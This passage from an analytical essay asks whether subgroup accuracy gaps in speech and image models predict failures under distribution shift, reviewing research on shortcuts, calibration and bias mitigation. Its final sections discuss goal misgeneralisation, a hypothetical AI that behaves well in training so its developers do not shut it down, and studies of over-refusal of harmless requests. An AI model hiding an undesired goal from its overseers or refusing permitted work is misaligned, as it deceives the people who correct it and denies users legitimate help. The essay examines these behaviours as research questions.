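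This theorem concerns gaps in calibration rather than accuracy. In the earlier disease example, the best possible predictor was 9 points more accurate for one group, yet its probabilities were correct for both, so it would pass any test of multicalibration. A recogniser would fail such a test if it reported 90% confidence in its words for every accent but got only 75% of them right for one. An auditor using this theory should therefore compare confidence with accuracy in each group, as well as comparing word error rates.

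Later work has extended the guarantee but still assumes that the true reweighting lies in the collection. *HappyMap* (2023) applies the guarantee to prediction and to measuring uncertainty, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to the target.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove that a predictor calibrated on a rich enough collection of groups comes close to the best possible one in every target population, provided that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If that relation changes, no single predictor can be best everywhere, because the same input calls for different answers in different populations. They can then guarantee only that adjusting the predictor's outputs alone would not improve it much. Even this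 guarantee requires defining groups by outcomes as well as inputs, and with too many such groups, no predictor can meet the calibration requirement. For example, to be calibrated on the group "people who will die within 15 years", a predictor of death within 15 years would have to know the outcome in advance.

### Only what the data already contains

All these guarantees cover only reweightings of data already collected, so they don't extend to kinds of recording that are absent from it. In the notation above, $w(X)$ divides by how common an input is in the source, so it is undefined for inputs that never occur there. Li, Namkoong and Xia generalise their measure to cover a very wide range of shifts, but even the general version excludes shifts that introduce inputs the original population could not produce.

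Suppose the error rates of 5% and 25% in the first example came from recordings in a quiet studio. The ceiling of 25% then holds for any mix of the two accents in that studio, but on a noisy street the error rate could be 60% for everyone. If the test set had included a few street recordings, a shift to street noise would have been another reweighting of the test data, which the theory covers. More varied test data therefore extends the theory to more shifts, but not to conditions that nobody thought to include, which are the ones that worry alignment researchers.

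An accent missing from the training data is a similar case, but its share in training is zero, so reweighting the data cannot prepare a model for it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, count this as one of four basic types of subpopulation shift, along with shortcuts, under-represented attributes and rare labels. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that the algorithms improved performance on small groups under some of the four types but not others.

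Unrecorded attributes cause further trouble. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides the shifts that language models face into observable and unobservable parts, and argues that established corrections deal only with the observable part. The researchers calculate how badly a model might do for a given strength of the missing variables. This is useful for planning, but someone usually has to assume the strength.

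The gap itself can also change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound how far a disparity $\Delta$ between groups can grow between a source $S$ and a target $T$. If group $g$ shifts by at most $B_g$, and each unit of that shift can add at most $L_g$ to the disparity, then

$$\Delta(T) \le \Delta(S) + \sum_g L_g B_g.$$

A model with no disparity between groups now can therefore have a large one later. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with models that predict income from US census data. A model trained on a state's 2014 data could become less accurate on the same state's 2018 data, while the gap between groups in the rate of high-income predictions widened.

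### A shortcut, a false alarm and a miss

If distribution shift only changed the proportions of subgroups, a gap would predict only what happens as its own subgroup's share grows, which is little more than the weak reading. The strong reading holds only if a gap and some other failure share a cause, such as a shortcut.

Suppose a bank wants software to sort phone calls into two equally common categories, lost cards and balance questions. Older callers, who make up 90% of the total, mostly report lost cards while they are out and ask about their balance from home, so the presence or absence of street noise predicts the right category for 95% of their calls. Younger callers make both kinds of call from anywhere, so for them street noise predicts the right category only 50% of the time. The callers' words are the feature the bank intends the software to use, and a model that relies on them is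 right 85% of the time for both groups.

Relying on noise gives an average accuracy of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, compared with 85% for relying on words. If a model can use only one of the two features, training for average accuracy will favour the noise, and the resulting model will be 45 points less accurate for younger callers than for older ones. Training for average accuracy would favour the words if younger callers made more than about 22% of the calls. Group DRO would favour the words with any mix of callers, because accuracy for the worst group is 85% with words and 50% with noise.

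Suppose older callers' habits reverse, so that they report lost cards from home and check their balance while out. The noise then indicates the correct request in only 5% of their calls. Average accuracy falls to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, so anyone who had taken the gap as a warning would have been right.

But two other models show that the warning isn't reliable. The first relies on words. It gets 95% of older callers' calls right, but the younger callers' phone line is so bad that their words are lost, and the model can only guess. Its accuracies of 95% and 50% are the same as the shortcut model's, but the reversal doesn't lower them, so the gap is a false alarm. The second model relies on noise in a bank where young and old callers have the same habits, so the shortcut is right 95% of the time for both. This model has no gap, but its accuracy falls to 5% when everyone's habits reverse,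 so checking for a gap would miss the problem.

| Model | Older callers | Younger callers | Average | Gap (points) | Average after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on words | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 85% |
| Relies on noise | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 45 | 9.5% |
| Relies on words, bad line for younger callers | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 45 | 90.5% |
| Relies on noise, same habits in both groups | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |

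The two middle rows have the same average and the same gap, but their results after the reversal differ by 81 points. So we cannot prove the strong reading from a model's average and gap alone. Whether a gap is a useful sign depends on how common each kind of model is in practice. Suppose 30 of 100 equally accurate models rely on a shortcut. If 20 of those 30 have a large gap but only 14 of the other 70 do, then 20 of the 34 models with a gap (59%) rely on a shortcut, compared with 10 of the 66 without one (15%). The gap would then be a useful signal, though far from proof. If two-thirds of the other 70 also had a gap, it would not help identify the models that rely on a shortcut. Only measurements on real models can show which case is closer to the truth, particularly as models that score alike on ordinary tests can behave differently elsewhere (underspecification).

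A gap exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well for one of the subgroups. Younger callers expose the reliance on noise because noise is unrelated to why they call. Sagawa and colleagues ensured that their groups would differ in this way by defining them by the shortcut itself, for example by separating waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. Auditors usually choose accents, ages and dialects for other reasons, so it is partly luck whether a given shortcut works less well for one of those groups.

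The reversal also goes beyond the earlier ceiling. The shortcut model's accuracy would be at least 50% on any mix of older and younger callers, but the reversal lowers it to 9.5%. With finer groups, though, the reversal is a reweighting, because 5% of older callers' calls already broke the usual pattern and the reversal raises that share to 95%. If a developer had included both noise level and reason for calling in $Z$, the worst-case measure would have shown that the shortcut models always fail on the calls that break the pattern, and it would have detected the miss as well. But a developer who already suspected the noise could simply add street noise to some quiet recordings and see whether the answers changed.

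### Are all these biases equivalent?

*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, by Sushant Mehta, claims a much tighter link between these problems. It measures a model's bias as

$$\mathcal{B} = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y),$$

which is how much the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ reveals about a person's group $A$ once the right answer $Y$ is known. Its main theorem concerns a model applied to two different problems. If the bias is nearly the same in both, and the inputs overlap enough, then the worst-group accuracies are supposed to be nearly the same too. One consequence is a conversion rate between shortcuts and imbalanced data. When the two possible answers are equally common, a shortcut of strength $k$ should do as much damage as an imbalance of $(1+k)/(1-k)$ to 1, or 19 to 1 for a strength of 0.9.

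If the theorem were right, results about shortcuts would carry over directly to subgroup gaps, but it can't be correct as stated. $\mathcal{B}$ is zero whenever a model treats the groups alike, even if it does badly on both. In the bank where both groups have the same habits, a change in those habits could make noise useless for everyone. The accuracy of the model that relies on noise would then fall from 95% to 50% in both groups. Its bias would be zero before and after, and the old and new inputs would overlap by 55%, well above the paper's typical threshold of 20%, so the theorem implies that worst-group accuracy should not change at all. The fault seems to lie in a step of the proof that infers similar losses from similar bias.

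The experiments are too weak to support the claim even as a rule of thumb. Mehta compared six pairs of problems and reports that the predicted differences in worst-group accuracy matched the observed ones to within a point. But the observed difference was more than 3 points in three of the pairs, although Mehta states in the abstract that the equivalences hold within 3%. Mehta reports an observed difference of 3.7 points between the hair colour and income prediction tasks, but elsewhere lists their worst-group accuracies under standard training as 47.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 24 points. The 3.7-point figure may come from another training method, but Mehta does not explain it in the paper and had not released the code.

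Even a correct version of the theorem would not support premise 3 much. The more often different faults produce gaps of the same size, the less anyone can infer from a gap about how the model will behave when conditions change.

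## Whether a gap predicts failures under other shifts

Premise 3 can hold only as a tendency, because a model's average accuracy and subgroup gap do not determine how it will perform when conditions change. Most of the relevant measurements on real models come from image recognition. They link particular gaps to particular failures and show little sign of a general brittleness underlying them all.

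### What a fair test would need

Suppose researchers collected several dozen speech recognisers and measured each one's average accuracy on ordinary recordings ($A$), its accent gap ($G$) and its failure rate in street noise ($F$). Since poor recognisers tend to do badly at everything, the number to look at is the *partial correlation* between $G$ and $F$, which takes out what average accuracy already explains:

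$$r_{GF\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GF} - r_{GA}\,r_{AF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{AF}^2)}}.$$

Here $r_{GF}$ is the plain correlation between gap and failure rate, and $r_{GA}$ and $r_{AF}$ are the plain correlations of each with accuracy. If more accurate recognisers have smaller gaps ($r_{GA} = -0.7$) and fail less in noise ($r_{AF} = -0.9$), these correlations alone would produce a correlation of 0.63 between $G$ and $F$. Finding $r_{GF} = 0.63$ would therefore be no evidence for premise 3, but a value of 0.75 would support it, because the partial correlation would be 0.39.

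The noise test should use only mainstream speakers, because otherwise the same accent errors would count towards both $G$ and $F$. It would also need about 50 recognisers to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.39.

There appears to be no published test of this kind for speech recognisers, so the argument's central inference seems to be untested in the field where it originated. The closest accent studies were designed for other purposes. Metzger and colleagues had 16 recognisers, enough to detect only a very strong correlation (about 0.67), and they compared accents, not noise levels. Haq and colleagues' recordings for NatWest had both accents and added noise, but the study covered only 11 set-ups and aimed to find out how wrong words lead to wrong tool calls.

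### Training the same model many times

An easy way to hold average accuracy fixed is to train the same model repeatedly with different *random seeds*. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so each seed produces a slightly different model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently in use. In the 2022 version, they distinguish this from a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used, in which the training data itself points to the wrong solution. When a procedure is underspecified, some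 of the models it returns may rely on a shortcut while others do not, and the developer's usual test won't show which ones do.

In one experiment they trained a standard image classifier 50 times and a larger one 30 times. Within each set, the copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers then gave them *stress tests*, evaluations on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pixelated or blurred pictures. Here the copies differed much more. But a copy that did well on one stress test did not reliably do well on another. The correlations between tests were weak, and D'Amour and colleagues report that every 95% confidence interval included zero. (They describe the correlations as Pearson's in the text and Spearman's in the figure, which makes little difference here.)

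These results count against the idea of a single underlying brittleness. Suppose there were one, $B$, and that each model's failure rate on stress test $j$, on a standardised scale, were

$$F_j = \lambda_j B + e_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on $B$, and $e_j$ is whatever is peculiar to that test. The correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ would then be $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. If $B$ accounted for half the variation in each test, every pair of tests would have a correlation of 0.5. Samples of 50 or even 30 models would usually detect that. But an interval centred on zero would run from about −0.28 to 0.28 with 50 models, and from −0.36 to 0.36 with 30, so a weak common factor could easily have gone unnoticed.

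Because the copies had the same average accuracy, the experiment meets the main condition of the strong reading. If trouble with pixelated pictures doesn't predict trouble with blurred ones, an accent gap probably doesn't predict trouble with traffic noise. However, all the copies in each set had the same architecture and training data. If general brittleness comes mostly from those, the copies would all be about equally brittle, whatever their seed. Models with the same average accuracy but different architectures or training data may differ more, as the CLIP-based model and DenseNet did on satellite photographs.

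D'Amour and colleagues also trained 10 copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on each skin type, using a dermatologists' scale that runs from I (very fair) to VI (very dark). The copies seemed to differ by more than sampling error only on type IV ($p = 0.03$). They tested several skin types, so this one result could be luck. Copies of a language model also differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman, and the correlations between different language stress tests were again weak.

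If the random seed affects a model's gap, part of any measured gap is due to chance. A developer could then retrain the model with a different seed and see the gap shrink without having fixed anything.

### How much average accuracy already explains

Across models of very different quality, performance on familiar and unfamiliar data is much more closely linked. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data as well. If each model is a point on a graph of one against the other, the points often lie close to a straight line. The formal condition is

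$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ are the model's accuracies on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, $a$ sets the slope, and $\epsilon$ is how far a model may stray from the line. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small differences in accuracy mean more.

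A subgroup gap can improve predictions only if average accuracy on familiar data doesn't fully determine accuracy on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. The training X-rays came from four collections and the unfamiliar ones from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on unfamiliar ones was 0.86, so the first explained 74% of the variation in the second (0.86²). That leaves 26% for a subgroup gap or anything else to explain. This remainder matters most to a developer choosing between good models with nearly equal averages.

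Salaudeen and colleagues argue that average accuracy on unfamiliar data hides large subsets on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. This challenges the view of many researchers that accuracy on the line means harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that relied on one should do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere.

To find such subsets, they recorded whether each model classified each unfamiliar example correctly. An algorithm then searched for the set of $S$ examples that made the correlation as low as possible:

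$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) \quad \text{with exactly } S \text{ examples in } s,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is accuracy on the selected examples. The algorithm used 60% of the models for the search. The researchers used another 20% to choose the best version and the last 20% to measure the final correlation. They repeated the process for several values of $S$ on each of several tasks:

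| Task | Correlation, all unfamiliar examples | Correlation, selected subset | Subset's share of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 0.86 | −0.60 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 0.98 | −0.96 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides (one hospital) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 41% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.89 | −0.40 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 0.81 | −0.33 | 8% |

The toxic comments come from CivilComments, where the unfamiliar data differs from the familiar data in how often people mention groups such as women, Muslims or Black people. The models that did best on familiar data did worst on 25,000 of the collection's 52,823 comments. The chest X-ray result is less certain than it looks in the table, because the correlation in the paper's appendix is −0.46 for a subset of the same size. But the correlation was −0.83 with 70% of the X-rays.

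The researchers chose the subsets for the very property they then reported, and a search through 71,433 X-rays for those on which good models fail will find some. Testing on held-out models partly addresses this problem. The pattern reappeared in models that played no part in the search, usually even when they had a different type of architecture, though less strongly. A random pattern would not have reappeared. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and small sets of the examples that models most often got wrong mostly had correlations near zero, so the selected examples are not just hard ones.

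However, the researchers tested the subset on held-out models but not on held-out X-rays. To establish that the subset is a real category, someone would have to describe it, collect new X-rays that fit the description and find the same reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues tried using AI models to describe the subsets of natural photographs, which produced descriptions such as "frost" and "motion blur", but they found the results inconsistent.

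The large shares in the last column can also mislead, because a correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large. Suppose a better model gains 30 points on a quarter of the X-rays and loses 1 point on the rest, which puts it 6.75 points ahead overall. If the search removes the quarter where it gained, the remaining three-quarters can show a strongly negative correlation even though the loss there is only 1 point.

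At least one reversal also disappears when the models' ranks are correlated instead, which limits the influence of a few extreme models. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold under this measure, but in their appendix the rank correlation for the tumour subset in the table is +0.28. For the toxic comments it is still −0.73, so that result is the most convincing of the five.

For premise 3, it matters that averages can hide failures in unfamiliar data as well as in familiar data. A test of whether gaps predict failures could find no link if it averaged over all the data from a new hospital. But an ordinary subgroup audit might also miss the subsets where these failures occur. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how many had medical devices visible, but the differences seem fairly modest. For example, 68% of the selected set had one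 category of lung-lining condition, compared with 61% of the full set. Comparing patients with and without that condition would barely show the reversal.

Vision-language models that can classify pictures without training on the task also showed no reversal. Their weakest correlation across five image tasks was 0.62. This may be because they had not learned the shortcuts in the training collections, or because the test pictures were already in the internet data they were trained on.

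### Regional gaps and robustness scores

Few studies have measured both a subgroup gap and performance under other shifts on the same models. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) did so in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, testing 98 image classifiers on photographs of household objects from around the world. The photographs came from DollarStreet, which has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE, which has 61,000 from six regions. Residents of the homes took and labelled the pictures. The gap is the difference in accuracy between Europe, where the models did best, and Africa, where they did worst.

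They compared these gaps with accuracy on ImageNet, long the standard image recognition dataset, and on three of its robustness tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions, and objects in unusual poses and places. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy rose by an average of 63 percentage points on the robustness tests but by only 19 on DollarStreet. The DollarStreet gap more than tripled, because accuracy improved almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa.

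Someone who picked the model with the smallest gap would therefore have chosen one of the least robust. This contradicts a simple version of premise 3, but it doesn't refute the strong reading, which compares models with the same average accuracy. Part of the increase is arithmetic, since very weak classifiers, like very weak language models, can't have large gaps. Among more capable models the rise was small, from an average of 14.5 points for the ResNets, an older family of networks, to 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, ImageNet scores didn't predict the size of the gap.

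A smaller comparison in the same paper comes much closer to the right test. Richards and colleagues looked at six versions of one network, ResNet-50. One had standard training and the other five had techniques meant to make them more robust, such as AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each training picture. Their ImageNet accuracies are within 2.3 points of each other:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on robustness tests | DollarStreet gap (points) | GeoDE gap (points) |
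|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 30.3% | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| Deep AugMix | 76.7% | 32.9% | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Texture debiasing | 76.7% | 31.1% | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.4% | 30.1% | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 32.5% | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 29.4% | 16.1 | 4.4 |

If premise 3 is right, the versions with larger gaps should do worse on the robustness tests, and they do, slightly. The correlation between gap and robustness is −0.49 for DollarStreet and −0.31 for GeoDE. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations are −0.46 and −0.53. But with six models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so these results are at most a reason to repeat the comparison with many more models.

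A more basic problem is that the two gaps in the table do not rise and fall together, even though both compare Europe with Africa on household objects. Their correlation across the six versions is −0.23, and most of the techniques narrowed one gap slightly and widened the other. If the gap on one collection does not predict the gap on another of the same kind, it is unlikely to predict failures under more distant shifts.

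### Whether one gap predicts another

The size of the accent effect seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, at least in audio models, and not just an accident of the recordings. *VIBE* ranked models by accent effect on two collections of recordings, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.76 ($p = 0.004$). The model DeSTA had the largest effect in both. The rankings were similar even though the collections differed a good deal. The larger one had 406 non-native speakers who all read the same paragraph, while the smaller one had different sentences and a partly different set of first languages.

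A stable measurement is necessary for prediction, but it isn't enough. Both rankings measure accent effects, and neither involves noise, new topics or any other shift. *VIBE* also measured how answers changed with the speaker's gender, using recordings of 91 actors, which allows a slightly harder test. After averaging each model's scores over the five tasks, the ranking by gender effect has a correlation of 0.48 with the accent ranking from the larger collection and 0.20 with the one from the smaller collection. With 12 models these figures are very rough, but they suggest that an accent effect predicts other accent effects better than it predicts a gender effect.

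The scores can also agree because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will have a low score on any collection. When models reviewed job candidates, the researchers found that most rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and deserving average pay. Part of the 0.76 correlation could therefore reflect how varied a model's answers are, regardless of what it has learned about accents. *VIBE* also measures differences in content, not errors, so even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence of whether a model that misrecognises accented speech also misrecognises speech in traffic.

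### Whether closing a gap helps elsewhere

Experiments that change a model can give better evidence than comparisons between existing models. If a gap and another failure have the same cause, removing that cause should reduce both.

Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet image classifier, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a label, on pictures from DollarStreet. The DollarStreet gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. On GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining and has a different set of objects, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and average accuracy rose from 65% to 77%. Memorising the DollarStreet pictures therefore can't fully explain the improvement. But both collections show household objects from different regions, so GeoDE tests the same shift with new photographs. The result supports the view that better regional data fixes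 regional gaps, which is close to the weak reading.

A case from medicine fits the strong reading better. A model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex, and balancing the numbers of men and women in its training data did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the gap disappeared. Here the gap came from a shortcut that could also fail at a hospital that uses drains differently.

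Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* and build four tasks to imitate it. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the right answer for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, it gave no information about the answer for either sex. With ordinary training, all four models had a gap of 3 to 12 points between the two subgroups on familiar data. When the shortcut stopped working, their overall scores fell by 9 to 25 points. The gap correctly signalled the drop in all four tasks, but only because the researchers had designed them so that the shortcut worked better for one subgroup.

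They then applied four standard methods for reducing bias, including Group DRO, and varied the groups that the methods had to treat equally. The natural choice is the groups that show the gap, which here means men and women. This made performance on the new data worse in 10 of 16 experiments. It did not close the gap either. Averaged over Group DRO and a simpler method that balances the training examples, the results were:

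| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-served subgroup | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| The subgroups that show the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Combinations of shortcut and right answer | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Combinations of shortcut, right answer and subgroup | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |

The differences of about a point are well within the variation between training runs, but the improvement of 7 to 9 points exceeds it. Balancing men and women left the pacemaker as predictive of the diagnosis as before, so training did not discourage the model from using it. Balancing the combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis removed that correlation, which narrowed the gap and improved performance on new data.

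Alloula and colleagues explain this by how closely reweighting each set of groups can match the training data to the test data. They measured the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It was 0.527 for the original training data, and reweighting by sex did not change it. Reweighting groups defined by shortcut and answer reduced it to 0.113, and using all three attributes reduced it to zero. The smallest achievable mismatch correlated with performance on the new data, with a strength between 0.73 and 0.97 depending on the task and method.

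A gap can therefore alert developers to a shortcut without identifying it. The researchers knew what the shortcut was in these experiments because they had planted it. A developer who sees that a model does worse for women would have to investigate before treating the data, and Alloula and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use these methods at all when the cause is unknown. Once developers have found the cause, though, they don't need perfect labels. Group DRO and the balancing method still beat ordinary training when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong.

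Even a method that targets the right groups may protect them only under the conditions in its training data. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this on the hair colour task in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. Group DRO again brought worst-group accuracy to about 89%, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 60% when the researchers changed the small group slightly, by training on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses.

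Average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4% after the change, because blond men make up only about 1% of the pictures. A developer who checked the gap on the usual test set would have reported it nearly closed, and one who checked the average after the change would have noticed nothing.

Accuracy fell less in other versions of the experiment. On a task with coloured digits, rotating the small group's digits by 90 degrees lowered worst-group accuracy from 73% to 66%. On the waterbird task, Jo and colleagues trained on waterfowl photographed on land and tested on seabirds on land. With some wrong labels corrected, accuracy fell from 94% to 92%. They did not include an ordinarily trained model in these tests, so Group DRO may still have been much better than ordinary training, even though most of its apparent success on blond men did not carry over.

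Their own method assumes that each group may change as well as grow. During training it shifts the network's internal description of every picture in the direction that does the most harm, within a limit of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$ and $\epsilon$ is a constant the developer chooses. Small groups get larger shifts because a few dozen pictures are a poor guide to what the rest of the group looks like. This raised accuracy on blond men with glasses to 72%, while accuracy without the change in test conditions stayed at 90%. So training explicitly for unfamiliar conditions helped protect against the change, which closing the gap alone had not done.

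The same problem occurs between hospitals. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues found that models used signs of patients' demographic groups as shortcuts when diagnosing disease. Correcting for these shortcuts closed gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. The models that stayed fair tended to be those that encoded less information about patients' demographic groups. For a developer who wants a model that generalises well, the amount of demographic information it encodes may be a better guide than the size of the gap on the original data.

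## Whether the inference extends to safety training and goals

A performance gap in speech transcription or object recognition means a system works worse for some people than for others. Alignment researchers worry more about systems that work skilfully towards the wrong result, or that refuse harmful requests in some conditions and comply in others. Premise 4 is that what holds for skills also holds for these failures.

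### Losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in a random order it did not know in advance. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though its input included its mounting penalties. It still steered competently past obstacles but scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

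They also turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, but lost little reward. Shah and colleagues count only the earlier failure as goal misgeneralisation, because their definition requires the model to keep the abilities needed for the intended goal and to behave in a way that fits some other goal.

A recogniser that writes "pin" for "pen" is more like the agent with the upside-down view. It has lost some competence, and nothing suggests that it is working towards a different transcript.

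### One cause for both?

The case for premise 4 is that both failures can start with underspecified training, in which a substitute rule scores about as well as the one the developers intend. The agent could earn the same reward in training by finding the correct order or by following the bot. A classifier could recognise waterbirds by the bird or by the water. The training score did not favour the intended rule strongly enough in either case, so the result depended on which rule was easier for the model to learn. A subgroup gap caused by a shortcut is evidence that the training data left this kind of ambiguity.

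Shah and colleagues also argue that shortcuts show developers often fail to include the relevant variety in training data even for image classification, and that anticipating every relevant condition is harder still for a more general system. This version of the argument is fairly persuasive because it doesn't require a common mechanism inside the models. But it is a reason for caution about all training data, so it wouldn't help anyone tell which of two models has the wrong goal.

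One objection is that the link is partly a matter of definition. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour alone, and they accept that a classifier which identifies wolves by the surrounding snow has the goal of detecting snow. By that standard, a recogniser that writes "bid" for a New Zealander's "bed" could have the goal of writing what an American would have meant by that sound, and be very good at it. Some accent errors would then already be goal misgeneralisation, and premise 4 would be true of them but uninformative. The sphere agent is more worrying than a snow detector because it combined several skills over many steps to reach the wrong result.

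A more capable speech recogniser usually makes fewer errors, but a more capable agent with the wrong goal pursues that goal more effectively. Shah and colleagues imagine the extreme case of a system with an undesired goal that can predict its developers will shut it down if it acts badly. In training, it would behave exactly like a system with the intended goal. It could also transcribe every accent perfectly, in which case a subgroup audit would find no performance gap to signal the undesired goal.

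Sometimes the training data clearly rewards the wrong thing. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed tips when someone asked how to shoplift. It may have learned to be informative because its training included few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the model may have learned what they rewarded. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. The same difficulty arises when a model marks down an accent, since it may have learned a shortcut or inherited a prejudice from its training data.

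It is also unknown how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of its frequency. Without knowing that frequency, nobody can work out how much a subgroup gap should raise the estimated risk.

### Refusals and stated identity

Researchers can study safety training more directly than goals because they can count refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentence fragments on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some requests introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others gave no identity and phrased the instruction in AAE, Singlish (an English variety spoken in Singapore) or standard English. The fragments were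 the same in every version.

Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B, from Google, did so quite often. A *hard refusal* is an explicit statement that the model will not or cannot help. A *soft refusal* avoids the task in some other way, in most cases by asking for clarification or for the rest of the prompt. Each row of the table covers 2,201 fragments:

| Version of the request | Soft refusals | Number of hard refusals |
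|---|---|---|
| User stated to be Black | 28.6% | 7 |
| User stated to be white | 20.0% | 15 |
| User stated to be Singaporean | 18.5% | 6 |
| AAE, no stated identity | 5.3% | 3 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.3% | 5 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 0.7% | 2 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses safety training, but the table doesn't support this for AAE. A plain request in standard English received slightly fewer soft refusals than one in AAE, so the large difference is between requests that state an identity and those that don't. Even requests that stated a white identity received soft refusals at more than four times the rate of the plain request. Singlish did have a clearly lower rate, but the researchers tried only one wording of it, and another might have given a different result.

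The 8.6-point difference between the Black and white versions is harder to dismiss because only one word changed, but it is less clear that safety training caused it. It is reasonable to ask about an unfinished sentence, and only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were hard refusals. In the versions with a stated identity, fragments about politics and religion drew more refusals than those about gender, which fits the researchers' view that Gemma is reacting to sensitive words. However, they did not test Gemma without safety training. Since every request was harmless, the results concern excessive caution, not whether the model protects anyone.

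### What safety training costs in other languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, provide the missing comparison, although for languages instead of dialects. They compared models with and without safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The test requests sounded sensitive but were harmless (a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would fit). Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which version's answer was more helpful. The *safety cost* in language $L$ is how often the version without safety training won:

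$$C_L = P(M_{\text{without}} \succ M_{\text{with}} \mid L).$$

The extra burden on speakers of $L$ is $C_L - C_{\text{English}}$. Comparing two versions of the same model helps separate the effect of safety training from any weakness the model has in Thai. Yoon and colleagues also measured protection, which is how much safety training reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

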